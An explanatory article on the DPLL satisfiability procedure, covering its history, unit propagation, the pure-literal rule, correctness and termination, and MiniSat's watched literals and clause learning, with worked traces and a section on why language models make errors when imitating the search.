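# The DPLL algorithm and unit propagation: how SAT solvers search and why language models struggle to imitate them

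## Satisfiability, clauses and search in text

The Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland (DPLL) procedure determines whether a logical formula can be true. Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published it in 1962, building on Davis's work with the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Most complete solvers in use today, meaning those that always reach the right answer given enough time, descend from it. Engineers use these solvers to verify chips and software. More recently, researchers have used DPLL to test language models, because every step follows an exact rule and a short script can check a model's output against the procedure.

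### Formulas made of clauses

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x₁ or ¬x₁ ("not x₁"). A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), so it is true when at least one of them is true. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with "and" (∧), so it is true only when all of its clauses are true.

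A small example comes from DIMACS's *Satisfiability Suggested Format* (1993), a document that a research centre at Rutgers University circulated for a challenge among solver writers:

(x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

The middle clause has a single literal, so x₄ must be true. That makes ¬x₄ false, so the first clause is true only if x₁ or x₃ is true. The last clause is true if x₂ is true or x₃ is false. Making x₁ and x₄ true and the other two false makes every clause true. This is a satisfying assignment, and a formula with at least one is satisfiable. The example has four, out of sixteen possible assignments. Adding the clauses (¬x₁) and (¬x₂) makes the formula unsatisfiable. With x₁ false, x₃ must be true, which requires x₂ to be true, but (¬x₂) requires it to be false.

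Solvers take such formulas as plain numbers. In the DIMACS notation the example becomes:

```
c a small example
p cnf 4 3
1 3 -4 0
4 0
2 -3 0
```

A line starting with c is a comment. The line starting with p specifies a CNF formula with 4 variables and 3 clauses. After that, each nonzero number stands for a variable, a minus sign negates it, and 0 ends the clause. The 1993 document let clauses run across line breaks, and its sample file started the third clause on the same line as the second. The *Benchmarks* rules of the SAT Competition, an annual contest among solvers, now require each clause and its closing 0 to be on the same line. Researchers often use this notation, or a plain-English version of it, when they give formulas to language models.

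The two verdicts need very different evidence. To back up "satisfiable", a solver only has to print a satisfying assignment, and anyone can go through the clauses and check. No single assignment can back up "unsatisfiable", because the claim is about all of them. Under the SAT Competition's *Output Format* (2026), a solver that reports a formula unsatisfiable in the main track must therefore also write out a proof, which a separate program then checks. (It may also answer "unknown".)

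### Why not try every assignment?

A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so 20 variables give 1,048,576. In *Modern SAT Solving*, Fichte considers a 2.4 GHz processor that checks one assignment per clock cycle, which is a generous assumption. Such a processor would check all the assignments for 20 variables in less than half a millisecond. For 100 variables there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ assignments, and it would need some 17 trillion years, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. The smallest problem on Fichte's chart, a car-repair diagnosis, has 100 variables, while a chip verification problem has half a million.

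Nobody knows whether a cleverer method could always avoid the explosion. SAT matters so much to theorists because it is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates quickly into it, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. TU Graz's *SAT Solvers* (2022) notes that SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method for SAT exists.

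For more than twenty years, many researchers also worked from a stronger guess, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time for SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, even with only three literals per clause. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 by finding an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that. This is a major theoretical result, but it makes no difference in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula of that size. The new algorithm also leaves open whether SAT has a fast method in the sense above, since a running time can grow more slowly than an exponential and still outgrow every fixed power of the input size.

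SAT solvers work in practice because the formulas people care about are usually much easier than the worst case. The computer scientist David Mitchell recalled that in 1989, when he wrote his first solver, solving a formula of a few hundred clauses on a research workstation was impressive. By the mid-2000s, free software on a home PC could handle many industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of clauses. He attributed this to better algorithms, better programming and bigger machines, crediting each with a speed-up of several orders of magnitude. He also warned that these solvers do poorly on some families of formulas, including those built to have only long proofs.

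### From elimination to splitting

Davis and Putnam were interested in SAT mainly as a step towards having a computer prove theorems in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". Their plan was to negate the theorem, generate concrete instances of the negation, and repeatedly test whether the instances so far contradicted each other. Each test is a SAT problem, and earlier programs had got stuck on these tests. Paul Gilmore's program ran for 21 minutes on an IBM 704 with one fairly short formula and got through seven instances without finding a contradiction. In their 1960 paper, *A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory*, Davis and Putnam reported refuting the negation of the same formula by hand in under half an hour.

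Their procedure has three rules. Two of them set variables whose values are forced or can do no harm, and DPLL kept these almost unchanged. The third eliminates a variable p by pairing every clause that contains p with every clause that contains ¬p. Each pair (A ∨ p) and (B ∨ ¬p) produces a new clause (A ∨ B), and the rule then deletes all the clauses that contain p or ¬p. This is safe because A must hold if p is false and B must hold if p is true, so at least one of them always holds. Logicians now call this way of combining clauses resolution. In the DIMACS example, eliminating x₃ merges the first and third clauses into (x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ x₂), and the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one was.

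Davis and Putnam calculated that for R variables the method stops after at most 2(R − 1) steps. They concluded that the work grows linearly, not exponentially, and expected that formulas likely to arise in practice would rarely get much more complicated along the way. The step count is correct, but the steps can get larger and larger. If p occurs in ten clauses and ¬p in another ten, one elimination replaces those 20 clauses with as many as 100, most of them longer than before, and the next elimination starts from that larger set.

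Logemann and Loveland ran into this problem when they tried to program the procedure on New York University's IBM 704, whose fast memory held 32,768 words. *A Machine Program for Theorem-Proving* (Davis, Logemann and Loveland, 1962) explains that they changed the procedure because elimination made the clauses more numerous and longer after only a few uses, which was prohibitive with so little fast storage. Many of the new clauses were duplicates. The program removed them, which helped somewhat, but on harder problems the total length of the clauses still grew uncontrollably.

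To avoid the explosion in memory use that elimination could cause, Davis and his co-authors replaced it with what they named the splitting rule. The rule takes a variable p and produces two smaller formulas, one with p false and one with p true. The original is unsatisfiable if and only if both smaller formulas are. The program worked on one of them in fast memory and saved the other on magnetic tape. When it reached a contradiction, it read back the most recently saved formula. Each split can double the number of cases, so the running time can still explode, but the formula in memory only ever shrinks.

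Their second reason, which matters at least as much for modern solvers, was that splitting often produces new clauses with a single literal. Fixing the value of p deletes a literal from some of the clauses, so a clause with two literals may be left with one, which must then be true. Elimination seldom produces single-literal clauses because it combines existing clauses into new ones.

The splitting idea predates the 1962 paper. The 1960 paper stated it as a fact about formulas in CNF and again in the argument for why elimination is valid. Davis (2001), in *The Early History of Automated Deduction*, traced it to an unpublished report that he and Putnam wrote for the US National Security Agency in 1958, where it appears as the "rule of case analysis". He wrote that splitting replaced elimination because elimination "used too much RAM". He also regretted that later writers had called both versions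 the Davis–Putnam procedure.

The new program took under two minutes to prove the formula that had defeated Gilmore's program. It could handle one or two thousand instances, where earlier programs had managed ten or twenty. But it failed on a textbook algebra exercise, proving that a left inverse in a group is also a right inverse. The team calculated that it would need to generate at least 3,003 instances, and it ran out of memory at about 1,300. Testing for satisfiability was no longer the weak point. The team also suspected that the choice of which variable to split on was "quite critical" to the length of a run, but they did not test this, and their program took the first variable in its table.

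### What a language model has to work with

The 1962 program had a working copy of the formula that it could overwrite and a tape for the cases it had postponed. A language model doing the same search in text has neither, which contributes to most of its errors.

A language model works on text cut into tokens, short strings that may be a word, a piece of a word, a number or a minus sign. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that pass the tokens through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention scores every earlier position for its relevance to the current one and averages their contents, weighted by those scores. The scores depend on some of the model's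 weights, which are set during training and do not change while the model generates text.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of dependent steps while producing one token. A search with thousands of steps has to be spread over thousands of tokens. The model does this in its chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its answer, and reasoning models are trained to write long ones. The chain of thought is the model's only written working memory. Attention also uses internal values at earlier positions that never appear as words, but these are computed entirely from the text up to that point, and the model has no separate table for the current value of each variable.

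A language model also cannot erase what it has written. When a solver undoes a guess, it restores the earlier state and discards the withdrawn values, but a model can only add a sentence saying that it is backtracking. If it wrote "x₇ = true" four hundred tokens ago, then backtracked and wrote "x₇ = false" fifty tokens ago, both statements are still in the text, and every later check of a clause containing x₇ depends on attention picking out the newer one. Using the old value once can make an otherwise correct search end in the wrong verdict.

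Whether a language model can do DPLL involves several questions, and an experiment usually answers only one of them. One is whether any setting of a transformer's weights makes it carry out the procedure correctly. Someone can settle this by writing down the weights, without any training. Another is whether training will find such weights. A model that learns from worked examples may pick up a shortcut that does well on formulas like those examples but fails on longer ones.

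A general-purpose language model that can explain DPLL well may still fail to carry it out reliably over a long run, because small error rates add up. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, errors are independent and the model never catches one, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of being error-free, and a run of 5,000 steps has less than a 1% chance. Real models do sometimes notice their mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

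A language model can delegate part of the search to a program that tracks the current assignment while the model chooses the next guess, or it can write the formula and leave the whole search to a solver. The second approach removes the model's errors in long searches, but the model must still translate the problem into a formula. Mistakes in translation are harder to notice because a solver will correctly solve the wrong formula without any warning.

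## A small formula solved by DPLL, step by step

DPLL builds a partial assignment, a set of truth values for some of the variables, one literal at a time. At any point, each clause is true, false, or open, meaning that it has no true literal yet but at least one unset literal. A false clause is a conflict, because no values for the remaining variables can make it true.

An open clause with a single unset literal is a unit clause. All its other literals are false, so the last one has to be true. Unit propagation makes that literal true and repeats, since each new value can create more unit clauses. *General Search Strategies*, a textbook chapter, gives an example about a party. If Alex goes, Bill goes; if Chris goes, Alex goes; if neither Alex nor Bill goes, David goes; and Chris is going. The last fact is a unit clause, so propagation sets Chris, then Alex, then Bill to true without guessing.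 The rule about David then holds whether he goes or not.

When propagation stops, DPLL looks for a pure literal, one whose negation appears in no open clause. Making it true satisfies every open clause that contains it and makes no other open clause harder to satisfy. If there are no pure literals, DPLL guesses a value for an unassigned variable. This guess is called a decision, and the search may have to reverse it later.

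### The procedure

In the pseudocode below, F is the list of clauses and A is the partial assignment, which is empty at the start.

```
DPLL(F, A)
  loop
    if some clause is false under A:
        return "no solution"
    if some clause is a unit clause under A:
        add its last unset literal to A
    else if some literal is pure in the open clauses:
        add that literal to A
    else:
        leave the loop
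  if every clause is true under A:
        return A
  choose an unset literal ℓ from an open clause
  result = DPLL(F, A plus ℓ)
  if result is an assignment:
        return result
  return DPLL(F, A plus ¬ℓ)
```

A result of "no solution" means only that no solution agrees with the values in A. The formula is unsatisfiable if the outermost call, which starts with A empty, returns "no solution". In this version, each inner call works on its own copy of A, so when a guess fails, the caller backtracks by returning to the shorter assignment it had before the guess.

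Presentations of DPLL differ in whether they change the formula during the search. The pseudocode in the University of Maryland's course slides, *DPLL (Davis-Putnam-Loveland-Logemann) Algorithm* (2026), leaves the formula unchanged and passes the assignment to each recursive call, as we do here, though it omits the pure-literal rule. Darwiche and Pipatsrisawat (2008), in *Complete Algorithms*, simplify the formula instead. When ℓ becomes true, they delete every clause that contains ℓ and remove ¬ℓ from the remaining clauses. A clause with no literals left is a conflict, and a formula with no clauses left is solved. Both versions do the same search. The table below shows the assignment and the simplified clauses.

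### A run that finds a solution

The formula has five variables and eight clauses:

```
C1  (¬x₁ ∨ x₂)            C5  (x₁ ∨ x₃)
C2  (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃)      C6  (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)
C3  (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄)      C7  (x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ x₅)
C4  (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄)     C8  (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₄)
```

No clause has just one literal, so DPLL has nothing to propagate at first. The only pure literal is x₅, which appears once, in C7. In the table, a small d marks a decision, and the last column lists the open clauses without their false literals.

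| Step | What happens | Assignment | Open clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | none | all eight |
| 1 | x₅ is pure | x₅ | C1 to C6, and C8 |
| 2 | decide x₁ | x₅ x₁ᵈ | C1: x₂; C2: ¬x₂ ∨ x₃; C3: ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄; C4: ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ |
| 3 | C1 forces x₂ | x₅ x₁ᵈ x₂ | C2: x₃; C3: ¬x₃ ∨ x₄; C4: ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ |
| 4 | C2 forces x₃ | x₅ x₁ᵈ x₂ x₃ | C3: x₄; C4: ¬x₄ |
| 5 | C3 forces x₄ | x₅ x₁ᵈ x₂ x₃ x₄ | none; C4 is false |
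| 6 | backtrack, x₁ false | x₅ ¬x₁ | C3: ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄; C5: x₃; C6: x₂ ∨ ¬x₃; C8: ¬x₂ ∨ x₄ |
| 7 | C5 forces x₃ | x₅ ¬x₁ x₃ | C3: ¬x₂ ∨ x₄; C6: x₂; C8: ¬x₂ ∨ x₄ |
| 8 | C6 forces x₂ | x₅ ¬x₁ x₃ x₂ | C3: x₄; C8: x₄ |
| 9 | C3 forces x₄ | x₅ ¬x₁ x₃ x₂ x₄ | none; every clause is true |

The conflict is already visible at step 4, where C3 requires x₄ and C4 requires ¬x₄. If the search had used C4 first, it would have set x₄ to false and found the conflict in C3 instead.

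At step 6 the search removes x₁ and the three values that followed from it, but keeps x₅, which it set before the guess. It also records ¬x₁ without a mark, because false is not a guess now that true has failed.

The only one of the 32 possible assignments that satisfies the formula has x₁ false and the other four variables true. The search found it with one wrong guess, and it would have made none if it had tried x₁ false first.

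### One literal changed

Now replace the last literal of C8, so that the clause reads (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄). In the DIMACS notation this adds one minus sign. Steps 1 to 5 go exactly as before, because x₁ is true throughout that branch after the guess and C8 contains x₁. The runs part after the backtrack:

| Step | What happens | Assignment | Open clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | backtrack, x₁ false | x₅ ¬x₁ | C3: ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄; C5: x₃; C6: x₂ ∨ ¬x₃; C8: ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄ |
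| 7 | C5 forces x₃ | x₅ ¬x₁ x₃ | C3: ¬x₂ ∨ x₄; C6: x₂; C8: ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄ |
| 8 | C6 forces x₂ | x₅ ¬x₁ x₃ x₂ | C3: x₄; C8: ¬x₄ |
| 9 | C3 forces x₄ | x₅ ¬x₁ x₃ x₂ x₄ | none; C8 is false |
| 10 | no decision left to reverse | unsatisfiable | |

The new C8 is false exactly when x₁ is false and x₂ and x₄ are both true, as in the old solution. That was the only satisfying assignment, so the formula is now unsatisfiable. Searching the same two branches now shows that no solution exists, and a later section turns this argument into a written refutation.

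Unit propagation alone could not have reached this verdict. The changed formula is contradictory from the beginning, but it has no unit clause, so propagation cannot start until DPLL guesses a variable's value. Darwiche and Pipatsrisawat note that propagation takes time proportional to the size of the formula but is not refutation complete, meaning that it can miss a contradiction.

### Why the two shortcuts are safe

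Splitting on a variable loses no solutions because the search tries both values. Unit propagation and the pure-literal rule each try only one, so we must justify skipping the other.

Birnbaum and Lozinskii (2011), in *The Good Old Davis-Putnam Procedure Helps Counting Models*, give that reason by treating both rules as splits in which one half need not be searched. If a unit clause's only remaining literal is ℓ, setting ℓ false makes the clause false. That half therefore contains no solutions, and unit propagation loses none by skipping it.

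The pure literal rule has a different justification. If ℓ is pure, no clause contains ¬ℓ, so setting ℓ true removes the clauses that contain ℓ and leaves the others unchanged. Setting ℓ false leaves those other clauses unchanged and also keeps the ones that contained ℓ, each one literal shorter. Any assignment that satisfies this larger set also satisfies the smaller one, so if the formula has a solution with ℓ false, it also has one with ℓ true. The search therefore only needs to try ℓ true, though this may skip solutions with ℓ false.

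The DIMACS example from the previous section shows the loss. Its clauses are (x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄), (x₄) and (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), and it has four solutions. Both x₁ and x₂ are pure. Once the search makes them true, only x₃ is free, so the search misses two of the four solutions. It still correctly finds that the formula is satisfiable, but it can't count all the solutions, which is the problem Birnbaum and Lozinskii were working on. Their counting algorithm keeps the unit rule and drops the pure-literal rule. On the DIMACS example it would set x₄ true and could then split on x₃. With x₃ true, x₂ must be true and x₁ is free, which gives two solutions. With x₃ false, x₁ must be true and x₂ is free, which gives two more.

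Davis and Putnam called the two rules "elimination of one-literal clauses" and the "affirmative-negative rule". They justified each rule by showing that the formula is inconsistent after the step if and only if it was inconsistent before, which is enough when searching for a contradiction.

The pure-literal rule helps little with the running formula. Without it, the first run would set x₅ last, because C7 forces it once x₁ is false and x₄ is true. The second run would be one step shorter. Modern solvers mostly apply the rule once, before the search, if at all.

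### DPLL as moves between states

Recursive pseudocode leaves most of the search state implicit in the stack of unfinished calls. Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006) make it explicit in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*. In their "abstract DPLL", a state is either a special failure state or the formula together with the sequence of literals in the order the search set them, with decisions marked. Five rules define the legal moves between states.

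| Rule | When it applies | Effect on the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| UnitPropagate | some clause has one unset literal ℓ, and its other literals are false | append ℓ |
| PureLiteral | ℓ is unset and occurs in the formula, and ¬ℓ does not | append ℓ |
| Decide | ℓ is unset and its variable occurs in the formula | append ℓ with a mark |
| Backtrack | some clause is false, and the sequence contains a marked literal | cut the sequence at the last marked literal ℓ, then append ¬ℓ without a mark |
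| Fail | some clause is false, and the sequence contains no marked literal | go to the failure state |

The assignment column in the two tables above is already a sequence of this kind. A run with two decisions shows better what the marks are for. Here is the changed formula again, with x₃ as the first guess instead of x₁:

```
 0  (empty)
 1  x₅                    PureLiteral
 2  x₅ x₃ᵈ                Decide
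 3  x₅ x₃ᵈ x₁ᵈ            Decide
 4  x₅ x₃ᵈ x₁ᵈ x₂         UnitPropagate, C1
 5  x₅ x₃ᵈ x₁ᵈ x₂ x₄      UnitPropagate, C3
 6  x₅ x₃ᵈ ¬x₁            Backtrack, C4 is false
 7  x₅ x₃ᵈ ¬x₁ x₂         UnitPropagate, C6
 8  x₅ x₃ᵈ ¬x₁ x₂ x₄      UnitPropagate, C3
 9  x₅ ¬x₃                Backtrack, C8 is false
10  x₅ ¬x₃ x₁             UnitPropagate, C5
11  x₅ ¬x₃ x₁ x₂          UnitPropagate, C1
12  failure               Fail, C2 is false
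```

At line 6 the search reverses x₁ and keeps x₃. At line 9, ¬x₁ has no mark, so the search goes back further, to x₃, the last marked literal. This run reaches three conflicts instead of the earlier run's two, only because it began with a different variable. On a formula this small, the runs differ in length by two lines.

A reader can check each line of such a trace using only the line before it, the formula and the name of the clause involved. Line 7 uses C6, which is (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃). Line 6 makes x₁ and ¬x₃ false and gives x₂ no value, so C6 forces x₂ to be true. To check line 9, the reader confirms that C8 is false under line 8, finds the last mark, and confirms that everything from that mark on has been removed. It helps if the trace names the clause behind each forced value. *The DPLL Algorithm* (Worrell, 2024) writes the clause above the arrow. Solvers that learn new clauses from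 conflicts also need this record.

The rules determine which moves are legal but not which one to make next. Dijkstra and Ahrens (2026), in *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq*, give a run on the formula (x₁) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) that begins by guessing x₁, although the first clause already forces it. This adds an extra backtrack, but every move is legal and the result is correct. They also define a fixed strategy, which looks for a conflict first, then for a unit clause, and guesses only if it finds neither.

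Anyone grading traces has to choose between these two standards. A grader that applies the rules will accept many different traces for the same formula, but one that compares the text with a particular solver's output will reject correct runs that took the clauses in another order.

### Why the search ends and misses nothing

Counting shows that the changed formula has no solution. Sixteen of the 32 assignments make x₅ true, and eight of those also make x₁ true. Of these eight, C1 rules out the four with x₂ false, C2 rules out two more, C3 one, and C4 the last. Of the eight with x₁ false, C5 rules out four, C6 two, C3 one, and the new C8 the last. If one of the sixteen assignments with x₅ false were a solution, it would remain a solution with x₅ changed to true, but all the assignments with x₅ true have been ruled out.

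Nieuwenhuis and colleagues prove, for their rules without PureLiteral, that every unmarked literal follows logically from the formula and the decisions before it. UnitPropagate preserves this property because the new literal follows from a clause and values already in the sequence. Backtrack preserves it because, if the formula, the earlier decisions and ℓ together lead to a false clause, then the formula and the earlier decisions imply ¬ℓ. In the trace above, ¬x₁ at line 6 follows from the formula and x₃, and ¬x₃ at line 9 follows from the formula alone.

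Fail applies only when no marks are left. Every literal in the sequence then follows from the formula, but together these literals make one of its clauses false, so "unsatisfiable" is the correct answer.

The other verdict is easier. Suppose the run has stopped in some state other than failure. As lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics point out, every variable must have a value, or Decide would still apply, and no clause can be false, or the search would have to backtrack or fail. Every clause is therefore true. (The pseudocode stops a little earlier, as soon as all clauses are true. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues note that real solvers usually find it cheaper to fill in the remaining variables than to keep checking for this.)

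The proof fails for pure literals, because they need not follow from the formula. In the DIMACS example x₁ is pure, but the formula has a solution with x₁ false. Dijkstra and Ahrens repair the proof with a separate case for literals that one can make true in any solution while keeping it a solution. This amounts to adding each pure literal to the formula as its own clause. Doing so may remove solutions, but by the argument above it never removes all of them, and every unmarked literal follows from the enlarged formula.

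PureLiteral requires that ¬ℓ occur nowhere in the formula, while the pseudocode checks only open clauses. After x₁ becomes false in the first run, x₄ is pure in the pseudocode's sense, because the two clauses containing ¬x₄ (C4 and C7) are already true, but it is not pure in the formula as a whole. Setting x₄ to true is still safe inside that branch, but its purity depends on the values set so far, so the solver must undo the assignment when it undoes those values. Dijkstra and Ahrens proved only the stricter rule correct, and mention that the looser one would need a local version of their extra case.

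Does the search always stop? It reverses its own steps, so one might worry that it could go round in circles. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues rule this out with a score. Cut the sequence at each decision, and for each stretch write down the number of variables minus the number of unmarked literals in the stretch. For the first run, with five variables, the scores from step 1 onwards are:

(4), (4, 5), (4, 4), (4, 3), (4, 2), (3), (2), (1), (0)

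To compare two scores, we pad the shorter one with fives and read both from left to right, like words in a dictionary. The first difference decides which is lower. UnitPropagate and PureLiteral lower the last entry. Backtrack removes the last stretch and adds one unmarked literal to the stretch before it, which lowers that stretch's entry, as from (4, 2) to (3). Decide adds a five at the end, which leaves the score unchanged, but it also sets an unset variable, so it can happen at most five times in a row. The score never rises and can take only finitely many values, so the run must end.

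Dijkstra and Ahrens checked all of this, including pure literals, in Rocq, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only when a small trusted program has verified every inference. The development is 3,555 lines long. Their result covers the rules but doesn't guarantee that a person or program applies them correctly.

### What each step requires

The rules are short, but carrying out a step means getting several small things right, and the mistakes do not all cost the same.

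When the search gives a literal a value, it has to find every clause that the value affects. At step 6 of the first run, x₁ becomes false. C1, C2 and C4 become true, while C5, C6 and C8 each lose a literal and may now be unit clauses or conflicts. C7 also loses a literal, but it is already true. The 1962 program by Davis and colleagues kept two linked lists for every variable, one of its plain occurrences and one of its negated occurrences, so it never had to read through the whole formula. It also kept a "ready list" of literals waiting for a value, and reported a contradiction as soon as it tried to put both p and ¬p on the list. In the first run that would have happened at step 4, with x₄ and ¬x₄. The solver that Dijkstra and Ahrens extracted from their proof has no such index and searches through plain lists. The largest example it managed had 155 variables and 1,135 clauses.

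Overlooking a unit clause only slows the search, which can still guess the variable and backtrack if the guess is wrong. Overlooking a conflict can produce a false "satisfiable", but testing the final assignment against the clauses will reveal the error. Mistaking another clause for a unit clause is more dangerous, because the search then sets a value that nothing forces and never tries the opposite. It may therefore call a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, and with no assignment to test, only a check of the trace will find the error.

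To recognise a unit clause, the search needs the current value of every literal in it. Identifying the current value is the difficult part, because the first run assigns x₃ and x₄ twice each, and only the latest value counts.

The search also has to mark which values were guesses. If the mark on x₁ is missing in the first run, the search finds no guess to reverse when C4 is false at step 5, and it reports "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution. The opposite mistake is to mark ¬x₁ as a guess after the backtrack. If that branch fails too, as it does in the changed formula, the search flips x₁ back to true, fails as before, and never stops.

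Finally, backtracking has to undo the failed guess and every value derived from it. Undoing more than that doesn't change the verdict as long as the search works the extra values out again, but undoing less can make the verdict wrong. Suppose the search guesses x₁ true in the formula (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂). The first clause forces x₂ to be true, which makes the second clause false. A correct search withdraws both values, sets x₁ false, gets ¬x₂ from the third clause, and has a solution. A search that leaves x₂ true finds the third clause false with no guess left to try, and wrongly reports "unsatisfiable".

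On the running formula, checking only the final answer would not reveal the same mistake. The failed branch leaves x₂, x₃ and x₄ true, and these values happen to form the only solution when combined with ¬x₁ and x₅. A search that undid only x₁ would therefore still give a correct answer.

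## MiniSat and hard formulas: what learned clauses save and where search still explodes

The DPLL rules determine which moves are legal, but a usable solver also has to find unit clauses quickly among many thousands of others and make good guesses. MiniSat shows how modern solvers do this, and it is small enough to read in full. Eén and Sörensson, in *An Extensible SAT-solver*, presented it in 2003 as a minimal reference program of under 600 lines of C++. With ten minutes per formula it solved 158 of 177 test formulas, against 157 for BerkMin and 147 for zChaff, two of the best solvers of the time. (They had tuned an earlier solver of their own on the same formulas, so the comparison may flatter MiniSat a little.)

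MiniSat differs from the 1962 DPLL program mainly in how it handles a conflict. DPLL reverses its last guess and keeps no record of why the guess failed, while MiniSat works out a reason for the conflict, stores it as a new clause, and may undo several guesses at once. This method, conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), dates from the mid-1990s. Its uses include checking hardware and software designs, planning and bioinformatics (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, 2008).

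### Two watched literals

Mitchell estimates that competitive solvers spend 80 to 95 per cent of their time on unit propagation. Whenever a variable gets a value, the solver has to find every clause that has just become a unit clause or a conflict. Early clause-learning solvers kept separate counts of the true and false literals in each clause, and updated them in every clause that contained the variable.

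MiniSat avoids most of these visits with a scheme from the solver Chaff. A clause with two literals that are not false can be neither a unit clause nor a conflict. The solver therefore watches two such literals in every clause by adding the clause to a list for each one. When a literal becomes false, the solver checks only the clauses on that literal's list.

On each visit to a clause, the solver looks for an unwatched literal that is not false and, if it finds one, moves the watch there. Otherwise, it checks the other watched literal. If that literal is true, the clause is true and needs no action. If it is unset, the solver must set it to true. If it is false, the solver has found a conflict.

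Suppose the solver watches ¬x₁ and ¬x₃ in C4, the clause (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) from the running formula. Guessing x₁ makes ¬x₁ false, so the solver visits C4 and moves that watch to ¬x₄. When x₃ becomes true, the solver visits C4 again, finds no replacement for ¬x₃, and makes ¬x₄ true. If the search then undoes these assignments, the watches stay on ¬x₃ and ¬x₄, which are both unset again, so C4 needs no repair. If the search later makes x₁ true again, it does not visit C4.

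This works in general because backtracking only unsets literals, so a watched literal that was not false before cannot be false afterward. In a unit clause one watched literal is false, but it was the last literal of the clause to become false, so backtracking unsets it before or together with the other false literals. MiniSat stores its values in the order it set them, in a list called the trail, and backtracks by removing values from the end without touching any clause. A solver with counters has to correct every counter that the undone values had changed.

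Watched literals help most with long clauses. A learned clause can have hundreds of literals, but at any moment only two of them can make the solver visit it. Mitchell cites experiments in which a solver ran about eight times faster on average with watched literals than with counters. Part of the speedup came from memory access, because reading a clause from main memory took as long as executing 50 to 250 instructions, compared with 5 to 10 for reading it from the processor's cache. Watched literals don't help with two-literal clauses, since the solver has to watch both literals. These clauses make up 55 to 90 per cent of many hardware verification formulas, and some solvers keep them in a simpler list.

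Watched literals are also one reason solvers usually drop the pure-literal rule during search. To know that x₅ is pure among the open clauses, a solver has to know which clauses are still open. A solver with watches doesn't track this, because a clause can become true without the solver visiting it. Tracking it would take more work than the rule saves. Mitchell adds that clause-learning solvers tend to ignore pure literals anyway, because of how they choose guesses and how far they jump back.

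### Turning a conflict into a clause

MiniSat divides the trail into levels. Level 0 holds the values that follow from the formula without any guess. Each decision opens a new level, which holds that decision and the values that propagation derives from it. The solver records the clause that forced each derived value.

Suppose the solver works on the unsatisfiable version of the running formula and guesses x₅ first and x₁ second. Propagation after x₅ does nothing, but propagation after x₁ ends in a conflict:

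| Level | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₅ | decision |
| 2 | x₁ | decision |
| 2 | x₂ | C1 (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) |
| 2 | x₃ | C2 (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) |
| 2 | x₄ | C3 (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) |
| 2 | conflict | C4 (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) |

The solver now goes backwards through the trail. It starts with the false clause and combines it with the clause that forced the most recent value, using the resolution rule from Davis and Putnam's elimination method:

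```
C4                     (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄)
resolve with C3 on x₄  (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)
resolve with C2 on x₃  (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)
resolve with C1 on x₂  (¬x₁)
```

Each line replaces a value with its causes. C4 is false because x₁, x₃ and x₄ are all true. But C3 forced x₄ as soon as x₂ and x₃ were true, so x₁, x₂ and x₃ were already enough to produce the conflict. The solver stops when the clause has only one literal from the current level. Researchers have tried other stopping points, such as continuing until only guesses remain, but this one produced the most useful single clause in the experiments Mitchell cites.

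The learned clause (¬x₁) does not mention x₅, because x₅ played no part in the conflict. The solver jumps back to the lowest level at which the learned clause is a unit clause. That is level 0, since (¬x₁) has only one literal. The solver therefore undoes the assignments to x₁ and x₅, then makes x₁ false. Then C5, C6 and C3 force x₃, x₂ and x₄, and C8 is false. A conflict at level 0 depends on no guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

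Clause learning reached this result after two conflicts. Plain DPLL, with the same guesses and no pure-literal rule, reaches four. It fails with x₁ true and with x₁ false, then changes x₅ to false and fails in the same two ways again. With ten variables like x₅, all guessed before x₁, plain DPLL would reach 2,048 conflicts, while clause learning would still reach two.

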